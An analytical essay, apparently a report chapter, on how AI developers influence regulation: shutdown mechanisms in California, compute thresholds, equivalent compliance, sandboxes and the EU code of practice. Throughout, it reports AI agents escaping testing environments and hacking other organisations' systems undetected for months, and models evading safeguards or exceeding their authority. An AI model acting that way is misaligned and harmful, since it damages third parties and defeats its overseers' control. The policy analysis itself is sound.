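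Anthropic said afterwards that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. They did match, but that is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan. The January order had set the deregulatory direction before anyone commented. Several requests came from more than one company, and officials could have come up with others, such as federal testing, without any company's help. The White House also had not published a draft, so readers can't compare versions from before and after the comments, as they can with SB 1047.

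### California's four questions

Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 was narrower. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise, with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work. The Governor of California listed them as follows:

- placing independent verifiers inside the labs of large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations;
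- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control.

Two of the four questions revived ideas from the bill Newsom had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The attacks also explain the fourth question, because SB 53 requires companies to report only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a break-in by an escaped agent may involve none of these.

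The order contained no procedure for public comment. Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. The affiliations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) include no developer. Anthropic and OpenAI sent the governor their views anyway, on 15 and 20 October.

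### Who should stop a dangerous model

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted a literal switch, and their proposals are nearly the same in engineering terms. OpenAI preferred the term "emergency shutdown mechanisms" because no single button could stop every AI system. Depending on the problem, someone might have to halt a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its access to tools or the network, or suspend a service. Anthropic wrote of "circuit breakers" that could contain a fault in one agent, one customer's account, one deployment or the whole model, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*.

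They differ over who decides. OpenAI would leave the decision to whoever controls the operation, whether that is the developer, a cloud provider or a company that deploys the model. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a separate OpenAI policy paper, applies the same principle and urges governments to make developers, hosts, deployers and users each secure the systems they control.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a court rather than the company would decide whether to order a pause, and only if an independent check confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The pause could cover internal use and further development as well as public release, which matters because the recent break-ins happened during testing.

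OpenAI's design is faster because the developer's engineers are already watching the system and can isolate an agent within minutes, whereas Anthropic's procedure requires an evaluator's finding, a petition and a hearing. A court order would also achieve little if the company had never built the means to obey it. The weakness of OpenAI's design is that the company with the most to lose from a shutdown also decides whether one is necessary. The state could punish a developer that failed to act, but perhaps only after the damage. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly argued that independent overseers should examine what a developer failed to do as well as what it did.

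Both designs depend on somebody noticing the problem. Newsom's order referred to agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances "undetected for months". A shutdown mechanism doesn't help during those months, so who evaluates the models and how often is at least as important.

### Who evaluates, who pays and how often

The table sets the two letters beside the report that the state agencies produced in November.

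| | Anthropic | OpenAI | State agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | A court, at the attorney general's request | The company that controls the operation | State officials, if the company refuses to act |
| Who evaluates? | Independent evaluators with access to the strongest models and internal information | Independent technical evaluators, separate from compliance auditors | Verification organisations that the state licenses |
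| Who pays? | A common fund that the state manages | No proposal reported | Companies pay fees, plus a surcharge for public computing |
| How often? | Risk reports at least every six months | Compliance audits yearly; technical evaluations when serious risks appear | Throughout training, development and deployment |

Anthropic's fund addresses a conflict of interest, since an evaluator that depends on a lab for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters. A state fund would end direct payment by the labs, though evaluators would still need the labs' cooperation to get useful access.

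OpenAI's separation of the two jobs is sensible, because checking whether a company obeyed its own policy requires different skills from testing whether a safeguard works. OpenAI had resisted independent model evaluations in Massachusetts in August, so its support for them in October was a concession. However, if evaluators come only when serious risks appear, someone has to decide that they have appeared, and a developer that is slow to recognise a danger would also be slow to call for an evaluation. Anthropic's fixed schedule avoids this problem, but it may produce reports when nothing has changed and miss a model that a company trains and starts using between reports.

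Anthropic also wanted the six-monthly reports to cover models that a company uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than its public ones. OpenAI said serious risks should prompt a technical evaluation at stages that include internal use. Both companies supported wider incident reporting, including cases where a model evades its safeguards or exceeds its authority.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed their positions since 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now proposed that a state law include a shutdown requirement, though it still wanted California to develop common evaluation standards with NIST, the federal standards institute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried in 2024 about courts intervening before any harm had occurred. By 2026 Anthropic was proposing that courts should intervene before harm occurs if an independent evaluator has confirmed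 the danger.

### What the state agencies recommended

The agencies finished their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, by the deadline, and Newsom released it on 18 November. They went further than either company on emergency shutdowns. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they proposed letting officials order a model stopped at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. A judge would review the order only afterwards, whereas Anthropic had proposed review beforehand.

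That choice favours speed and accepts a greater risk of error. An official who wrongly shuts down a widely used model could disrupt hospitals, banks and other businesses that rely on it. The agencies tried to limit this risk by requiring the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and by ending the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident. The companies' engineering proposals are useful to the state here because officials can order a developer to isolate one agent only if the developer has built a way to do so. Otherwise, the least restrictive measure available may be to stop everything.

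The agencies recommended that the state set baseline standards for all developers, replacing the current system in which each company writes its own framework. Licensed verifiers would turn the baseline into tests, run them continuously and give regulators the unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked expertise. The agencies also suggested that officials might assign verifiers to companies, which would address the conflict of interest that Anthropic's fund was meant to solve. The surcharge on auditors' fees is meant to pay for CalCompute, a planned public cloud service.

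Other recommendations would be unwelcome to at least some developers. Companies would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) defines this as a model designing its own successor without human input. The accounts of the two letters mention no request for such a cap.

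The shutdown mechanisms cannot simply be credited to OpenAI, or the outside authority to Anthropic, because Newsom had asked about kill switches, outside verification and incident definitions before either company wrote. Any competent answer would have overlapped with their letters. The arrangements for choosing and paying evaluators are a better test of the companies' influence, since his questions did not cover them, but the state could also have taken that idea from other sources, including Saurous's testimony. The idea of licensed private verifiers is older. In 2019, Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar system in which governments would license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. An industry figure therefore did help develop the idea, but in a research paper seven years before the consultation.

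### Who brings the evidence

Because developers know things about their models that officials don't, they might overwhelm an agency during a consultation with technical material that nobody else can match. Scholars call this "information capture". Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in their 40 federal files on AI.

The researchers first removed comments under two pages long, most of which came from individuals. They also removed unreadable files, attached reports and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find every passage that cited a source, whether by link, footnote or reference list. To check its accuracy, they marked up 101 comments by hand, containing 4,813 pieces of citation text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for the different kinds of citation. It missed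 some citations and invented or misread others, but not enough to cast doubt on large differences between groups.

The study then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter. Long comments cite more sources, so the statistical model controlled for length. It also accounted for organisations that comment repeatedly and consultations that invite more citations than others.

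A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments from civil society organisations had 2.3 times as many, and those from universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. Trade associations' overall citation counts were closer to those of universities than to those of their own members, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments while their associations provide the legal ones. If so, anyone who judges a developer's case from its submission alone will underestimate the legal work behind it.

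About half of business comments contained at least one self-citation, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the businesses' self-citations, 64% were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities. That comparison is based on only 117 business citations, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further work.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies win by submitting more sources. They are weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the business group's 709 comments came from firms of every kind, and OpenAI or Anthropic may not resemble the average. A citation count also misses uncited evidence, such as a developer's description of an incident on its own servers, which may be the most valuable information it can give an agency. Tran and colleagues criticise companies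 that call for "evidence-based policymaking" while citing little, and suggest that such calls may be a way to delay regulation. The inconsistency deserves mention, but citation counts can't establish that delay is the motive.

The study's main limitation is that it measures what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. It did not record which policy each comment favoured or compare those preferences with the outcome, so it cannot show whether supplying more research gave a commenter more influence. A company that cited no research could still have got the policy it wanted through a meeting.

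### Whether comments change rules

Other researchers have studied influence directly, mostly outside AI. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Business comments were associated with changes in the direction businesses wanted, but comments from other groups had no such association with what those groups wanted. The association for business was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments. The question isn't settled, because earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage, and some later computer analyses of large sets of comments have found only weak links between requests and results.

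Love's more recent study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agency references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency's attention to a comment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the comment influenced the rule. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, especially comments from well-resourced groups. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, Love's explanation is that agencies want a record that will survive in court, and companies with good lawyers are the most likely to sue.

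The two findings are compatible because an agency can reject most of what businesses ask for and still accept more from them than from anyone else. Love's figure counts agency citations, and many comments are never cited, so it doesn't mean that a third of comments succeed.

Both studies concern binding rules, where an agency publishes a proposal and later a final text. The Action Plan and the California consultation had neither. Officials had no legal record to defend, which gave them one less reason to engage with a company's objections. They also had no proposal to defend, which may have left them more open to suggestions. Susan Webb Yackee later studied lobbying before a proposal appears and found that private contacts at that stage can shape what an agency proposes and sometimes keep a subject off its agenda. A developer's public submission may therefore be most useful as a guide to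 what the developer is asking for in private, where officials keep fewer records or none.

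## Asking for exemptions: thresholds, equivalent compliance and sandboxes

A company that can't stop a rule can still ask for an exemption, which politicians may find easier to grant than a veto or repeal. It can seek a favourable threshold, credit for obeying another regime, or a trial period during which a regulator suspends the rule.

### Thresholds of compute, revenue and spending

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the statutory text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Illinois's SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) uses the same figure, as does New York's RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

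Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", but the heaviest duties apply to "large" ones, which had revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, in the preceding calendar year. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original test was more than $5 million in computing costs for a single model and more than $100 million in total.

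The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would displace large parts of these state laws, reached the House in July 2026 (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). It keeps the compute threshold but uses both revenue and spending on AI development, measured over 36 months, to define "large" and "very large" tiers of developers (US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training in 2026 and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards. The laws count both stages, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer has no affiliates and earned $300 million in 2026. Over the 36 months before 1 January 2027, it earned $450 million and spent $2 billion on AI development.

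| Law | Test for heavier duties | The company's figures | Status on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | $300 million | Frontier developer, but not large |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | $300 million | Frontier developer, but not large |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | $300 million | Frontier developer, but not large |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force: large tier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | $450 million and $2 billion | Large |
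| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force: very large tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | $450 million and $2 billion | Not very large |

All four laws would cover this company, but the state laws would require much less of it than the FRONTIER Act. Under SB 53, it would publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework. The main penalty clause in Illinois's law applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine this company for hiding an incident. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to publish a framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

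Small changes in the figures would change the result. If its 2026 revenue were $501 million, the company would count as large in all three states. If it had used only 1 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, its total would be 9 × 10^25 and none of the four laws would apply.

The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold would cover laboratories that spend heavily while their sales are still small, but not those with almost no sales. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. It has not disclosed how much computing power it uses. All four laws would give such a company the lighter duties as long as its revenue stayed below $50 million, however large its training runs became.

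The usual argument for thresholds is that a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over far more revenue than a startup can, so a law without thresholds could protect the companies that already lead the market. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to AI investment would spare smaller innovators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments to SB 53 made the transparency report requirements less stringent for frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. Numerical thresholds are also predictable. A company can estimate its computing needs before training, but it can't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

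A fixed compute threshold is predictable, but compute is only a rough measure of capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the American threshold. DeepSeek still reported results comparable to those of leading closed models of the time. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those that once needed much larger training runs.

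Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, creates another gap. New York's original text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but SB 53 has no explicit provision for them, according to JD Supra.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover small models if they became dangerous.

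The laws already block some obvious ways of gaming the thresholds. A company can't stay below them by dividing training into stages or moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with little revenue, because the laws add up compute across stages and revenue across affiliates. But a company can still benefit from when its revenue is measured. If its revenue passes $500 million in February, it keeps its lighter state duties until the following January, whereas the FRONTIER Act would check its status every month.

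Companies in other fields respond to regulatory thresholds. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that French companies bunched just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations begin. This is only indirect evidence about AI developers, who would have to give up a more capable model to stay below a compute threshold. Reporting requirements alone are probably too light to justify that sacrifice, though heavier duties might.

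### The European carve-out for open models

If a developer publishes a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence, the EU's AI Act exempts it from preparing the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and to companies building on their models. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

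Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. A new model trained with that much computation would be too large for the European exemption but too small to be covered by any of the three state laws. Llama's licence would be another obstacle to the European exemption, since Meta required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not accept licences with that kind of restriction as open source.

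Developers of open models have a good argument that publishing a model already gives others much of the information that documentation would contain. A volunteer project may also have no compliance staff. But a developer can't recall published weights, so its mistakes are harder to correct. The American state laws contain no general exemption for open models. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deployment.

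### Equivalent compliance

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom to request equivalent compliance. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as complying with California's requirements if it signed the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane pointed out that OpenAI had announced that it intended to sign the code and had agreed to federal evaluations. He also asked for exemptions for smaller developers. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that inconsistent state rules would slow American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them.

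SB 53 adopted only a narrow form of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow it instead of the state's reporting rules. The table compares this with OpenAI's request and two Illinois texts.

| Text | What the developer does under the other regime | What it receives credit for |
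|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter | Signs the EU code or makes a safety agreement with a federal agency | State requirements for frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | Meets a designated federal standard for incident reporting | Incident reporting only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Meets a designated federal standard that also requires equivalent risk mitigation and independent audits | The whole Act, to the extent that it meets the federal standard |
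| Illinois SB 3444, as introduced | Follows a similar safety protocol, and either agrees to be bound by the EU code or gives a federal agency access for evaluations | The conditions for protection from liability |

The most important difference is that under SB 53, a developer that chooses the federal route and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law. Lehane did not propose a similar condition for signatories, although he may have assumed they would keep their promises. Both of his alternatives were also weak at the time, because the federal agreements were voluntary and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

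SB 53's equivalent compliance option may have little practical use until the federal government sets a suitable standard. The standard doesn't have to be binding, since the law accepts guidance documents. If California designated voluntary federal guidance, that guidance would become enforceable against any developer that chose to follow it. It is unclear whether the practices that federal agencies published in October 2026 would qualify.

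OpenAI's complaint about duplication is partly right. Lawyers disagree about how different the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The statutes support both views. California and Illinois require safety frameworks on the same ten subjects in nearly identical words, so one document could largely serve both states. Illinois adds an audit, a registration statement and a fee, and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A company can meet both deadlines by meeting the Illinois one, but it still has to report to two governments.

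Duplication is a weaker argument for replacing state duties with the EU code. The code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the frameworks themselves, with redactions allowed. A developer could therefore satisfy the code while giving Californians less information. The state would also have to rely on the Commission to notice and punish violations.

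Illinois's SB 3444 came closer to OpenAI's proposal, and OpenAI supported it in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). As introduced, the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, protected a developer from liability for certain catastrophes involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report or use one of the alternative routes. It lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would gain much more from having their compliance with another regime recognized here than under SB 53, because it could bar victims' claims against a negligent developer as well as reduce paperwork.

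By mid-2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on similar state laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described this as "reverse federalism", with states agreeing on safeguards before Congress sets a national standard. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. Similar laws reduce the cost of operating in several states without requiring one government to accept another's enforcement.

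### Sandboxes and waivers

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under special terms while officials observe. Utah created one for AI in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. Under a "regulatory mitigation agreement", the state can lower fines, give a company time to correct violations before it faces penalties, or adjust other requirements. The company must still follow every rule that the agreement does not change.

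To qualify under the 2024 law, an applicant must show technical expertise, enough money to meet its obligations, likely benefits for consumers that may outweigh the risks, and a plan to monitor and reduce those risks. The agreement limits who can use the product and how. It lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for another 12. The company must report incidents that harm consumers.

Utah's first agreement was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced another with Doctronic, whose system could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew prescriptions without individual approval. Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That result is encouraging, but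 it came from the company and did not test prescription renewals, so supervised use should provide better evidence.

Neither company is a frontier developer, and neither agreement waived a rule about catastrophic risk. Utah's programme is mainly useful to companies applying AI in fields that already have licensing rules. It may also help legislators. The state's AI office chose mental health as its first subject of study, and in 2025 Utah passed a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data.

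Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let companies that develop or deploy AI ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal regulations waived or modified. An applicant would have to identify risks of financial loss, deceptive practices and harm to health and safety, and explain how it would reduce them. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and Congress has not passed it.

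Cruz's bill covers only federal regulations, so it would not suspend SB 53 or other state laws. Because there are few federal safety rules for frontier models to waive, it would mainly affect fields such as medicine, finance and transport. The bill would let the White House office overrule an agency that refused a waiver, so officials who know less about a drug or aircraft could replace the specialist regulator's judgement with their own. Ten years is also long for a trial. If a product proves safe within two, the agency could change the rule for everyone instead of renewing one company's exemption.

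Unequal access is a problem even when the trial is safe. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that financial technology companies admitted to a British sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable companies that had not entered. A sandbox can therefore help a startup find investors, but it also gives the companies the regulator chooses an advantage over their competitors. Publishing the terms and test results would let those competitors learn from the trial. The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended sandboxes in which participants commit to sharing their data and results openly.

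## Refusing to sign: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

OpenAI asked California to give companies credit for signing the EU code of practice, but signing is voluntary. On 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, Meta announced that it would not sign. The AI Act still applies to Meta. By refusing, the company gave up the easiest way to show that it complies with the Act, but kept more freedom to argue that the Act requires less than the code does.

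### Eleven months of drafting

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but gives little detail on how. European standards bodies would normally supply the details, but that can take years, and these duties were due to start on 2 August 2025. The code supplied them instead, as Soder and Prović explain in *From Code to Compliance* (2025). The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed through workshops and written feedback.

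Developers had better access to the drafters than most participants. The AI Office held separate workshops where model developers met the working groups' chairs, while many civil society groups had to rely on large meetings and written comments. Two organisations that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, criticised this arrangement in April 2025. The AI Office had a practical reason for it, since developers know best whether a proposed test would work on their systems. But developers also had an interest in calling expensive tests unworkable. Verdict reported that when the final text appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs.

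The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, two months late. Its transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for documenting their models. The copyright chapter has five measures, on matters such as how a company's web crawlers collect training data. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. According to Soder and Prović, the drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time, although about 33 models were already above the Act's computing threshold.

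A company that follows the safety chapter writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It tests its models at set points for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It compares the results with its limits to decide whether to release a model, add safeguards or stop. It must also protect unreleased models from theft, send the AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents. A first report is due within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

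### Outside evaluators, from draft to draft

Developers and civil society disagreed about whether outsiders should test the most capable models before release, as they later did in Massachusetts. The Act requires developers to evaluate these models, but its preamble treats internal and independent external testing as alternatives. The code's first draft asked companies to allow independent expert assessment "as appropriate", which left them a lot of discretion. The third draft was firmer, requiring an external assessment before a company put a model on the market unless the company could show that the model was safe enough to go without one.

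CCIA's European office complained that the external assessments were burdensome. Civil society groups wanted to keep them, because a company that tests its own model also decides which results count as worrying. The final text requires independent evaluators in addition to the company's own tests, unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none.

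Civil society therefore preserved the principle, but with an exception that developers can use to avoid it. Allowing an exception when a company's search fails is realistic, since few organisations can do this work. However, the company decides which applicants are qualified, so the AI Office would need to check how hard the company searched.

The whistleblower provisions became weaker. In the third draft, companies made a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the authorities. The final text lists non-retaliation only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture and otherwise relies on the existing EU directive. Soder and Prović think the directive would probably not protect employees in the United States, where most frontier developers do most of their work. The AI Office has since opened a secure channel for reports from people who work with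 developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The channel can keep a worker's name confidential, but it can't reverse a dismissal in the United States.

### What the companies said

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also said he shared European businesses' fears that this overreach would hold back AI development in Europe. More than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission that month to pause the Act.

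Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out that the code contains a general statement that it neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. But the requirement to use outside evaluators is arguably stricter than the words of the law, even if it is a reasonable interpretation of a vague duty.

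His complaint about uncertainty is harder to assess. The Act is much vaguer than the code, so a company that relies on the Act alone has less guidance, but signatories don't have complete certainty either. In October 2026, more than a year after they signed, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret just one of the code's commitments. The study finds that the part of the commitment that most needs clarification is how a company divides responsibility for systemic risk among the people who own the risk, oversee it, monitor it and provide assurance.

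xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. In its statement of 31 July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would seriously harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach. Its position undermines any claim that the safety chapter was unacceptable to every company that disliked the code.

Google signed in full but published its reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. These concerns resemble Meta's, so the two companies may have disagreed less about the text than about whether it was better to object as a signatory.

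On 11 July, the day after the code was published, OpenAI had announced that it intended to sign. It saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Anthropic followed on 21 July, saying the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles it had long supported. The code's safety framework resembles policies that both companies had already written, though it adds requirements such as risk thresholds set in advance. Meta had published its own framework that February, so familiarity with such frameworks can't explain why it alone refused.

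Mistral, a French developer, signed the code even though it had earlier joined the calls to delay the Act for two years, which the Commission rejected. A company can therefore oppose the timing of a law and still comply in the way the regulator prefers.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and listed xAI separately as a partial signatory. The signatories no longer listed were all small organisations. Meta is still not on the list, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

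In July 2026 Meta agreed to sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of the month. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, linked the decision to labelling work that Meta had begun in 2024. Labelling is also much less of a burden on a developer than letting outsiders evaluate its models.

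### What refusal changes in law

Refusing to sign the code affects how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act and how the AI Office supervises it, but the Act does not penalize the refusal itself.

| | Full signatory | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | Apply | Apply |
| Proof of compliance | Following the code | Other adequate means, which the company must explain to the AI Office |
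| Focus of supervision | Whether the company follows the code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and access to models | Fewer expected | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
| Size of a fine | The Commission must take commitments under the code into account | No such commitments to consider |
| Role in applying the code | May join the signatories' taskforce | None on the taskforce |

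The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that a company that refuses to sign could submit a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's. Meta may therefore have to discuss the code at length to show that its own measures are sufficient. The AI Office says it may ask such companies for more information because it will know less about what they are doing. That is reasonable, but the prospect of extra requests also puts pressure on companies to sign.

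A company that signs only some chapters gets these advantages only for those chapters, so xAI must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

The Commission could enforce the rules from August 2026 for models released after 2 August 2025, but only from August 2027 for older ones, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Meta's older Llama models therefore have another year before enforcement could begin, whether or not Meta signs the code.

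### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. In extreme cases the Commission can also take a model off the market. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the Act, does not directly affect these powers.

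The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Office selected these companies for those two reasons, not for failing to sign the code.

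In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by AI agents during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

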